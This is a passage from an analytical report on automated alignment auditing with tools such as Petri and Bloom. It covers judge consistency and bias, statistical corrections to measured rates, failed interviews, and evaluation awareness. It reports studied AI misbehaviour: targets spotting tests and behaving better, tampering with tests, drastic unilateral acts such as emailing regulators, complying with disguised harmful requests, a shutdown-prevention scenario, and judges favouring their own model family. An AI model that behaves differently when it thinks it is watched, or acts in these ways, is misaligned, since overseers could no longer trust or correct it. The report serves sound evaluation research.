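Gupta and colleagues also had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models were very consistent, and Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation and for reasoning that misrepresents how the target reached its answer. They varied most on transcripts with high average scores, the ones a tester most wants to identify. Extended reasoning reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

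In preliminary experiments with Petri, Anthropic found that when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The scores were for "misaligned behavior", a deliberately broad category. Broad categories leave more to interpretation, which may be why Petri's judges were less consistent than the Claude models in Bloom.

Inconsistency limits how accurate a single score can be. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at r, and the variation is random, its scores can't correlate with perfect labels at more than √r. For r = 0.80 the ceiling is 0.89. Averaging k scores raises the correlation between repeated averages to

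kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With five scores per transcript, this figure is 0.95, and the ceiling rises to 0.98. A tester can therefore get more consistent results from an erratic judge by collecting extra scores. Anthropic sees some benefit in the variation when the aim is to explore, because a judge that always underrates a certain kind of transcript will cause testers to miss it every time.

Repeated scoring does not correct a judge's consistent errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A tester who checks only whether a judge's scores are repeatable could easily choose such a judge.

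o4-mini, one of the five judges in Petri's pilot study, had another fault that averaging is unlikely to fix. It tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and it rated worrying transcripts lower than the other judges did. If it gives no scores in between, it can't rank a mild case of flattery below a severe one, and moving the threshold from 7 to 4 has no effect. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini as the only judge, though a prompt written for it might help, since the existing one was optimised for Opus 4.1.

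### Leniency towards a judge's own family

A tester can correct the scores of a judge that is equally lenient to every target, but a judge that is lenient only to some targets can change their ranking.

In the pilot study, o4-mini consistently scored transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did. GPT-5 mostly agreed with the other judges, but it gave lower misalignment scores to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, all from its own developer. Anthropic is right to call this only a potential bias, because without human labels we can't tell whether GPT-5 was too lenient or the other judges were too harsh. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 agreed with each other more closely than any other pair, so deciding scores by a vote among the judges would also give one family's standard extra weight.

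Earlier research found that judge models recognise and favour text they wrote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later work linked this preference to model family and to how familiar the text is to the judge. If so, choosing a judge from another developer reduces the problem but may not remove it, because models trained on similar text may write alike.

Excluding a model from judging its own work can also reduce agreement with human experts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models to detect solutions that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula. The panel agreed with human experts on 77.7 per cent of solutions when every model voted on every solution, and on 75.4 per cent when no model judged its own. The researchers kept the exclusion because they wanted to compare models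 fairly.

Family bias is a smaller concern when a Claude judge scores only Claude models, because the judge may favour them all equally. The bias matters more when a tester uses that judge to compare Claude with competing models.

### How judge errors change a measured rate

The elicitation rate reduces each score to a yes or no, so a judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If a proportion p of the transcripts really show the behaviour, the expected result is

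observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term counts the cases the judge correctly flags, and the second counts its false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that the raw rate is generally wrong unless the judge is perfect.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts show sycophancy, a true rate of 5 per cent. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 32 of the 50 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. Its total of 51 gives a rate of 5.1 per cent, which is almost exactly right even though the judge missed more than a third of the real cases and more than a third of its flags are false.

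A second judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, detects 45 of the 50 sycophantic cases but wrongly flags about 48 others, so its estimate of the rate is 9.3 per cent. It detects more of the sycophancy than the first judge but gives a much worse estimate of how common sycophancy is.

| True rate | Observed with Se 0.64, Sp 0.98 | Observed with Se 0.90, Sp 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
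| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| 40% | 26.8% | 39.0% |

The misses and false alarms cancel at one true rate only:

p = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp)

The judge overestimates how often the behaviour occurs when the true rate is below this rate, and underestimates it when the true rate is above. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.64 the rate is 5.3 per cent, which is why its estimate was so accurate at 5 per cent. If a second target flatters people 20 per cent of the time, this judge reports 14.4 per cent and understates the difference between the two targets by more than a third. The more sensitive judge reports 22.0 per cent and preserves more of the difference.

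A sensitivity of 0.64 is realistic. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), two judges read records of attacks on a simulated bank's payment agent, and a program checked the agent's transfers to establish what had happened. Grok 4.6 identified 99.1 per cent of the confirmed cases, while Mistral Medium 3.5 identified 64.4 per cent and raised only 139 false alarms in a benchmark of about 226,000 evaluations.

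Uchibeke measured the two judges' agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.772 overall but 0.167 at the level where the agent hardly ever attempted a payment. The second figure is low partly because a few disagreements can lower κ sharply when nearly every answer is "no". The company behind the benchmark also develops the payment safeguard that the benchmark tests. A planned check of the judges against human labels was not finished.

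Errors also cancel out in real data. The panel used by Ren and colleagues missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and falsely flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions, yet its shortcut rate of 32.4 per cent was close to the experts' 35.2 per cent. In chemistry it found only 44 per cent of the confirmed shortcuts, but its rate was 30.9 per cent and the experts' was 33.0 per cent. A comparison of the rates alone would have made the panel look nearly as accurate as the experts.

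### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, she can reverse the formula:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

For the more sensitive judge, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05, the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

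The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labelled, and small errors in the estimates matter when the behaviour is rare. If she estimated specificity at 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 2.7 per cent, and at 0.97 it would be 7.2 per cent.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. With n transcripts scored by the judge alone, m₁ labelled transcripts that show the behaviour and m₀ that don't, it is approximately

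[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the more sensitive judge scores 1,000 transcripts, and people label 200 others chosen at random and find sycophancy in about 10. The corrected estimate is then 5 per cent, give or take 4.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.0 points, so for a rare behaviour the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. At a true rate of 40 per cent, the corrected estimate is more precise, with a margin of 5.5 points compared with 6.8 for the human labels.

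Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the human result and uses the judge to refine it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human labels. In the example with a 5 per cent rate, PPI++ reduces the margin to about 2.5 points. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.64 would give nearly the same margin because, when true cases are rare, its fewer false alarms make up for the cases it misses.

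Every correction based on sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) becomes unstable as Se + Sp − 1 approaches zero. At zero, the judge flags transcripts with and without the behaviour equally often. Judge A and Judge B differ in this quantity. Human labels can correct the overall rate a judge reports, but when the judge barely distinguishes the two kinds of transcript, its scores contain almost no information about the true rate.

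A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Mistral Large as judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, it was 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. Gemma's answers were harder for both judges to mark, and only one judge is from the Gemma family, so family bias can't be the whole explanation. On the maths questions, the Gemma judge did about equally well with both models' answers.

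Correcting one target's result with the judge's error rates on another can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose two targets both flatter people in 20 per cent of conversations. The judge detects 90 per cent of these cases for the first target but only 60 per cent for the second, which belongs to the judge's own model family. Its specificity is 0.95 for both, so the observed rates are 22 and 16 per cent. If the tester corrects both with the error rates for the first target, she gets 20 and 12.9 per cent, and the false gap grows from 6 points to about 7. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction sometimes added more error than it removed, and in one subject from the benchmark it reversed the order of the two models with apparent confidence. The remedy is for people to label some transcripts from each target, though this reduces the saving in human labour.

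Ren and colleagues' results show how error rates change with the material. Their panel falsely flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions to hard problems. On easy problems it flagged only 2.2 per cent of all solutions, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower. Correcting the easy-problem result with the error rates from the hard problems would give an impossible shortcut rate of about −33 per cent. The panel's tendency to miss cases also doesn't establish their claim that all their reported rates are lower bounds, because at the error rates they measured, false alarms would make the panel overstate any true rate below 30 per cent.

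### Whether larger judges are better

Several studies find that accuracy rises with size. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), larger models were consistently more accurate at picking the better of two answers, both when they wrote out a verdict and when they only produced a score. Among the judges that wrote out a verdict, larger ones were also less easily swayed by superficial features of an answer. A study cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* found that only the largest judges could align with people.

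But past a certain size, other differences between models can matter more than size. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges' scores with those of human annotators and found that 23 models agreed with the annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. The best of these had between 30 and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models available, and Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash Lite also did very well. OSS 120b's weak result in Bloom shows that a model with 120 billion parameters isn't necessarily a good judge.

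Comparisons within one model family are more informative because they hold more of the training constant. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested whether rewording the judge's prompt changed the verdicts of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models were not consistently more stable under rewording, but they seemed better at repeating a verdict when the prompt stayed the same. The 8-billion model was too inconsistent for a meaningful reading on two of the four tasks, the 14-billion model on one, and the 32-billion model on none.

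Size may also affect how much a judge gains from other improvements. In *Debatable Intelligence*, asking judges to reason step by step slightly helped most of the larger models but made some of the smaller ones worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that training models specifically as judges usually improved them. In one series, however, the training improved the 7-billion-parameter model but made the 3-billion-parameter model worse, perhaps because it learned quirks of the noisy training data.

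These studies mostly use short material, such as single answers or speeches. Capability could well matter more for the long, branching transcripts that Petri's judge reads, and Bloom's 40 transcripts are closer to those than short answers are. For a tester choosing between Sonnet and Opus as judge, the evidence moderately favours Opus, which costs only a few cents more per transcript.

The larger model can't score a transcript if it refuses to read it. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with a panel of three open models because it refused so often. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked judges to rate the interviewer's behavior, Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of 893 transcripts and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of Opus 5's refusals concerned weapons and hacking, so leaving those transcripts out would bias the results towards harmless subjects.

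### Small specialised scorers

A tiny model could compete with a frontier one at discrimination only if discrimination depended on more than general capability. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) tested a specialised scorer with 146 million parameters, which he trained from scratch in 14 hours on one graphics processor, on 720 replies from companion chatbots. Half the replies came from chatbots whose prompts encouraged sycophancy, emotional dependence or invented memories, and half from matched chatbots whose prompts required honesty.

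For each reply, the study examined whether the chatbot had received a prompt that encouraged the behaviour (exposure) and whether the behaviour appeared in the reply (manifestation). These differ because only 61.4 per cent of the replies written under such prompts showed the behaviour. Shin measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

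| Question | Small scorer | Frontier judge, yes or no | Frontier judge, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot received the prompt? | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
| Did the behaviour appear? | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.958 |

The small scorer beat the frontier judge only at detecting the prompt, and only when the judge had to answer yes or no. When the judge instead gave a confidence score in answer to a question written for that task, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The frontier judge did better under every format at detecting whether the behaviour appeared, which is what a tester normally wants to know.

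The comparison favoured the small scorer because Shin had fitted it to labelled examples of these same behaviours, while the frontier judge had no training for the task. But it also favoured the frontier judge, because another frontier model had produced the labels for whether the behaviour appeared. The judge's score therefore partly reflects agreement between two similar models.

The error rates matter more than the AUROC for measuring a rare behaviour. The small scorer caught nearly as many of the replies that showed the behaviour as the frontier judge did (67.1 per cent against 71.6 per cent), but it also flagged 24.8 per cent of the other replies, compared with 0.4 per cent for the judge. If 5 per cent of replies showed the behaviour, the scorer would flag 27 per cent of all replies and the judge 4 per cent.

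The scorer could still be useful as a cheap first filter. It caught 37 of the 64 replies that the frontier judge had missed. When a flag from either model was enough, the share caught rose to 88.0 per cent, but about a quarter of the other replies would also be flagged and need a second look. When both models had to flag a reply, they caught only 50.7 per cent but made no false alarms.

Combining several small general-purpose judges may be another alternative to one large judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than a single large model did. A panel can cancel out its members' individual quirks, but voting can't remove errors they all share.

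### Strictness and the wording of the rubric

Two judges can see the same faults but disagree about how serious they are. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows that this disagreement can easily look like a difference in ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and hidden tests established that 110 were faulty and 150 were correct. To find the faulty ones, each judge read each program eight times and labelled any problem it found as either serious enough to block the program or advisory.

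| What counts as a flag | GPT-5.6 Terra: faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra: correct | Stronger Anthropic model: faulty | Stronger Anthropic model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking problem in any reading | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any problem in any reading | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The stronger Anthropic model separates faulty programs from correct ones better than GPT-5.6 Terra does if every problem it mentioned is counted. If only blocking problems are counted, it flags faulty and correct programs about equally often. It had noticed many of the faults but called them advisory. Dong describes the analysis that counts every problem as exploratory, and the two models ran with different sampling settings, so the table doesn't establish which is the better reviewer. It does show that a tester who compares judges at a single threshold may reject one that is merely too strict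 or too lenient.

Changing the rubric can move a judge's threshold as much as changing the model can. Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Terra to "find what the visible tests do not cover" raised the number of faulty programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also appeared to rise by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be chance.

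Petri's judges occasionally gave a high score for misaligned behaviour even where the rubric ruled it out, apparently because the transcript contained something else worth noting. Anthropic found that adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes improved the scoring of misaligned behaviour, because the judges could record such things there instead.

Prompt wording that suits one judge may not suit another. When Ren and colleagues tightened their instructions, GPT-5.2 began flagging too many solutions, so they gave it the previous version and used the new one for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts for Bloom and Petri were shaped around Claude models, so comparisons that use them may understate other judges' accuracy. A tester who switches judges should expect to revise the rubric and recheck it against human labels.

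### Questions that reading cannot settle

A larger judge can understand a transcript better, but some questions can't be answered by reading the transcript alone. Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, but not for checking whether a complex mathematical solution is right, code works or a target has really finished its task.

The problem can be large in programming. GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged only 30 per cent of the faulty programs in Dong's main test even after eight readings. These cases were difficult because each program had already passed the tests the judge could see, and some may have been impossible to identify. Judges from three model families all failed to flag the same 57 faulty programs, and two other models rated 44 of these as cases where the instructions never specified the behaviour that the hidden tests required.

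Harder material also produces false alarms. When the judge reviewed single steps of scientific programs, it flagged 87.7 per cent of the faulty steps but also 68.7 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes because a step didn't solve the whole problem. Rewriting the task to focus on the step reduced these figures to 72.8 and 36.0 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the programs, found far fewer of the faults with both versions of the task. It may have been lenient towards its own work or less able to spot faults, but the study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

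People have the same difficulty when the transcript leaves out the evidence. In an experiment Shin describes, ten people judged whether a model had followed a required procedure in each of 29 sessions. The nine who read only the text agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance, and their majority verdict missed every session in which the model had followed the procedure. The tenth person, who also looked at the log of tool calls, was the only one who came close to the true rate.

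A program can settle some of these questions more reliably than any judge. Uchibeke based the benchmark's main results on the recorded transfers, so they were unaffected by Mistral Medium 3.5 missing a third of the cases. But a program checks only what it was written to check. In another of Dong's experiments, an automatic check caught all 49 reports whose numbers contradicted their sources. It caught none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result, but the judge flagged 23 of those.

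The interviewer in Petri and Bloom invents the tool results. A judge can therefore assess whether the target lied about the output it received, but a tester who wants to know whether the code works has to run it.

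## What a good judge can and cannot recover from a poor conversation

The fifth premise in the case for a split is that a tester can distinguish faults in the two stages and fix them separately. A better judge can rescore a letter that the first judge misread, but if Martin never asked for the letter, no judge can assess what the target would have written. A low score can therefore mean either that the target lacks the behaviour or that the interviewer failed to test for it.

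### How poor tests lower the measured rate

Call a conversation an adequate test if it gives the target a real opportunity to show the behaviour. For sycophancy, Martin might have to present a bad plan and object at least once to an honest answer. Suppose the target shows the behaviour in a proportion p of adequate tests and never in inadequate ones. If a proportion a of the conversations are adequate, and the judge catches a proportion Se of the real cases without false alarms, then

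measured rate = a × p × Se

With p at 20 per cent, this gives:

| Share of adequate tests | Judge catches 90% of cases | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 10% |

If a tester with the weaker interviewer switches to a perfect judge, her result rises from 9 to 10 per cent. That result still misses half of the behaviour, but she might take the small change as a sign that the measurement was nearly right. Replacing the interviewer and keeping the imperfect judge would have raised the result to 16.2 per cent.

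Human labels don't solve this either. If people label some transcripts and the tester corrects for the judge's misses, she gets 10 per cent. A person who reads a conversation that Martin left after the first reply will label the target honest, and so will the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge reads transcripts well, but not how the target would have answered the questions Martin never asked.

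The problem is worst for a tester who wants to show that a behaviour is absent. If she finds no cases in 100 conversations, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the measured rate is about 3 per cent. But if half the conversations are inadequate tests and the judge catches 90 per cent of cases, the target could still show the behaviour in nearly 7 per cent of adequate conversations.

If half of each target's tests are inadequate, two targets with true rates of 20 and 40 per cent would score 9 and 18 per cent, so their order and ratio stay the same. But if the interviewer delivers adequate tests 90 per cent of the time with one target and 50 per cent with another, two equally sycophantic targets would score 16.2 and 9 per cent.

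### Dropping failed conversations

The judge reads the interviewer's messages as well as the target's, so it can also flag conversations that failed as tests. Two of Petri's checks do this. Safety Research's *Scorer*, which documents an earlier version of Petri, calls them auditor_failure, for a test that the interviewer clearly failed to set up, and stuck_in_loops, for two models repeating themselves. Meridian Labs advises testers to drop or rerun the flagged conversations.

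In the example where half the tests are inadequate, the judge finds 9 cases in 100 conversations. If it also identifies all 50 inadequate tests and the tester drops them, the rate becomes 9 out of 50, or 18 per cent, the same as she would have got from this judge with a perfect interviewer. If the judge identifies only 30 of the inadequate tests, the rate is 9 out of 70, or about 13 per cent.

This repair assumes that failures have nothing to do with how the target would have behaved. Suppose that half of the scenarios are tempting, and the target gives in to 35 per cent of adequate tests there, compared with 5 per cent in the others. Its true rate across all scenarios is 20 per cent. The interviewer does well while the target wavers but loses its way after a flat refusal, so 80 per cent of its tests are adequate in the tempting scenarios and only 20 per cent in the others. With a perfect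 judge, the results are:

| | Tempting scenarios | Other scenarios | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Adequate tests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected cases | 14 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Rate before dropping failures | 28% | 1% | 14.5% |
| Rate after dropping failures | 35% | 5% | 29% |

Dropping the failed conversations corrects the rate for each kind of scenario but makes the overall rate less accurate. It was 5.5 points too low and is now 9 points too high, because 40 of the 50 remaining conversations come from the tempting scenarios. The tester can weight both kinds equally, which brings the average back to 20 per cent, but ten conversations then carry half the weight. She can also rerun each failed scenario until it produces an adequate test. That takes on average 1.25 conversations per usable result in the tempting scenarios and 5 in the others, which would cost far more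 than the split saves.

Neither remedy works if, within a single scenario, the target's refusal causes the conversation to fail. Petri's early interviewers, for example, tended to repeat a refused request. A judge could reasonably flag such a conversation as stuck in a loop, but the loop occurred only because the target kept refusing.

Suppose the target gives in during 20 of 100 conversations, and the interviewer gets stuck in 40 of the other 80. Dropping those 40 discards mostly good behaviour and raises the rate from 20 to 33 per cent. Keeping them may understate the rate, because the target might have given in to a different approach. The true rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if it would have held firm in all 40, to 60 per cent, if it would have given in every time. A tester can report that range, but it is too wide for most purposes. Neither Anthropic nor Meridian Labs reports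 how much more often firm targets trigger these flags, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used a stricter rule when comparing methods. If a judge refused to score a scenario under one method, they dropped that scenario for all of them. A tester could do the same with failed interviews, so that every target is compared on the same scenarios. Her results would then cover only scenarios where no interview failed, and these may be the easier ones.

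### Whether the judge notices the failure

Some failures are obvious enough for a simple program to catch, such as the run in which the interviewer wrote its tool calls as ordinary text and never started a conversation. Failures are harder to detect when the interviewer appears to be doing its job.

Jain and Sandhu tested this using the telecoms tasks in UserProxyBench, where the simulated customer sometimes has to change a setting on a phone. The software logs every change, so a program can check whether the customer made it. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer skipped a required action. Claude Opus 4.8, grading the customer's conduct against written criteria, passed 23 of the 54 on every criterion. In 20 of the 54, it applied a criterion directly relevant to the skipped action and passed the customer anyway, so missing criteria don't explain all the misses.

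The customer's words can be misleading. In one conversation, Gemma 26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode and then said it had waited a bit. It had made no tool call, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still received full marks for the task.

Counting the missed actions would change the models' fidelity scores on the telecoms tasks by only 1 to 7 percentage points and would not change their ranking. But a capable judge still missed more than two fifths of the known failures, and a log like this exists only where the interviewer operates real software. When Petri's interviewer invents a tool result, there is no separate record to check it against.

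*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* provides a broader test. It planted ten faults in simulated users, including a changed goal, stopping early and approving broken work, then checked whether three existing sets of quality measures gave the faulty users lower scores. The three sets detected six, five and six of the faults, even though a reliable drop in a single measure counted as detection. All three missed a user that favoured one agent, and their combined scores were even higher for users instructed to approve broken work than for normal ones.

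Using a weak detector to drop faulty conversations also discards many sound ones. With a cut-off that let through 5 per cent of the groups of conversations showing favouritism, the best existing benchmark kept only 10 per cent of the sound groups. The study's own measures kept 98 per cent and detected all ten faults. However, the researchers developed these measures to fill gaps they had found, and the measures rely on records of real users, which a tester who invents Martin doesn't have. The study did not include Petri's failure flags, so their accuracy remains unmeasured.

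### Conversations that look like tests

The interviewer can also spoil the test by sounding artificial, even if it asks all the right questions, because the target may detect that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. If it makes the target behave better, the transcript will show good behaviour, and even a perfect judge will score it accordingly.

The messages Petri's interviewers wrote as users differed from human messages in many ways that targets could notice. Anthropic compared a sample of them with human messages from LMSYS Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats. The interviewers used "curious" 233 times as often as people did, "genuine" 183 times as often and "compelling" 90 times as often. They also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and varied their sentence structure less. These differences appeared even though the interviewers were instructed to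 write in lowercase with uneven spelling and punctuation.

Some of the difference comes from the subject matter. Petri's scenarios often concern AI and ethics, which helps explain why "consciousness" appeared 107 times as often as in ordinary chats. The subject matter is a less convincing explanation for the use of "compelling" or the number of questions. There were also clues unrelated to style, such as messages dated 2024 in one scenario, which a target trained on later data could recognise as out of date.

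The judge can score awareness only when the target expresses it, for example by writing in its reasoning that the scenario looks like a test. A target could also recognise the test and say nothing. Souly and colleagues therefore used a measure called the realism win rate, and *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) later used it too. A judge sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so 50 per cent would mean it can't tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat expressed suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound.

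More realistic conversations can reveal behaviour that artificial ones miss. When Ahlqvist and colleagues revised each of the interviewer's messages 11 times to make it more realistic, Claude Haiku 4.5's average score for expressed awareness fell from 24 to 2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Its score for concerning behaviour rose from 23 to 36. The revised conversations also made subtler requests, so reduced suspicion may not be the only cause of the increase.

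In another of their experiments, the ordinary interviewer tended to state the harmful purpose openly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The more realistic interviewer made the harm part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, as Martin does.

Unrealistic tests can overstate bad behaviour as well as understate it. GPT-5.5's scores for concerning behaviour fell as the conversations became more realistic. Many of its high scores had come from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios where wrongdoing was documented, the model was bluntly ordered to stand down, and it had nobody to turn to. In more realistic settings, it raised its concerns with the people it was working for.

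In one experiment, Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's interviewer real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent but did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tampered with tests. They caution that a target may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in, and that even 32.8 per cent may be too low to change its behaviour. A tester can't assume a fixed correction for poor realism, because its size and direction depend on the target and the scenario.

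### The realism measures in Petri 2.0

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes intended to make targets less suspicious. Anthropic added a realism filter, a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the interviewer to be rewritten. It also revised the seed instructions by hand to add background details and varied names, remove language that suggested nobody was watching, and make opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and less obviously.

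They tested the changes on ten targets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as interviewers and three models as judges. For the Claude targets, the median reductions in expressed awareness were:

| Change | Median relative reduction |
|---|---|
| Revised seeds only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a target expressed awareness in 20 per cent of conversations, a 47.3 per cent reduction would bring that down to about 10.5 per cent. The researchers developed both changes by repeatedly trying to lower expressed awareness, and they have no firm evidence of how the changes affect unexpressed awareness.

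Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took less initiative when both changes were in place. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for misbehaviour were now so well hidden among ordinary material that some targets missed them. A more realistic conversation can therefore be an inadequate test, because a target that never notices an incriminating file hasn't shown how it would respond to one.

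The classifier can't remove every clue that a conversation is a test, because some clues are part of the scenario. A test about conflicting goals, for example, has to include them. Anthropic follows Souly and colleagues in separating awareness caused by the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from awareness caused by the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals.

Kissane and colleagues ran into this limit with a scenario in which the target learns that its operators will shut it down and has a chance to prevent it. The realism win rate was near zero, even with real codebases and system prompts. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real codebases and prompts to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Their judge, Sonnet 4.5, also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests. Even a better interviewer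 would have trouble making such scenarios convincing.

### Whether targets spot smaller interviewers more often

No experiment described here changes only the interviewer's size and measures how often the same target recognises a test. The closest evidence is in an appendix by Kissane and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 set up the same harmless coding tasks. Opus produced more realistic conversations in every condition. But a separate model judged the realism, and the experiment covered only three tasks, with three conversations per task in each condition. The interviewer also has to invent files and program output in coding tasks, so size may matter less in other conversations, such as a complaint about a brother-in-law.

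A smaller step down in interviewer model may reduce realism only slightly. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri conversations with Sonnet 4.6 as the target had a realism win rate of 10 per cent when Sonnet 4.6 was also the interviewer and 12 per cent when Opus 4.7 was the interviewer. The two figures come from separate experiments with slightly different sets of scenarios and different reasoning settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

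The capability of the model trying to detect the test made a much larger difference. With Opus 4.7 as the interviewer throughout, the win rate was 66 per cent when Haiku 4.5 was both target and realism judge, 12 per cent when Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, and 3 per cent when Opus 4.7 did. An interviewer that is convincing to a small target may therefore be unconvincing to a developer's best model, which testers usually care about most.

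Starting from real sessions can make up for some of a cheap interviewer's weakness. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had the interviewer, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4-Flash, continue them for up to three exchanges, steering towards situations where the target might exceed its instructions. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 when the interviewer built the same scenarios from scratch.

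The targets' responses also showed very little suspicion. A scan flagged 5 of the 900 continued sessions, where the target seemed unsure whether the situation was real, and 1 of 100 untouched sessions. None of the continued sessions contained an explicit statement by the target that it was in a test.

The comparison makes the interviewer's task easier because the judge sees the real opening along with the invented ending, so much of what it assesses is genuine. The results show that a cheap model can keep a coding session realistic for a few turns, but they don't show whether a larger one would do better, because the researchers didn't test one. The win rates also can't be compared with those of Kissane and colleagues, who used a different judge and different real transcripts.

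### Adding a second model to the live stage

A tester who worries about a cheap interviewer can assign a different model to Petri's realism filter, which by default requires each move to score at least 0.6 in Meridian Labs' current version. Otherwise the interviewer's model screens its own messages and may well miss the same oddities it missed when writing them.

Using a larger model as the filter can cost more than using it as the interviewer. Suppose Opus 5.5 reads the whole history and the new draft at each turn of the 30-turn example and writes a 100-token verdict. Without caching, the filter costs $1.48 and the Sonnet 5.5 interviewer $0.76, for a total of $2.23. Opus would cost $1.51 as the interviewer with no filter. With caching, the filtered version costs about $0.39 and Opus alone about $0.30. Rewrites would add to the cost of the filtered version.

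Ahlqvist and colleagues use a drafting procedure called critique refinement, in which a second model criticises each of the interviewer's four initial drafts and its replacement, then chooses the most realistic result. Each message takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons in total. The procedure raised the realism win rate from 10 to 26 per cent when Sonnet 4.6 was the target, and from 2 to 7 per cent when Opus 4.8 was.

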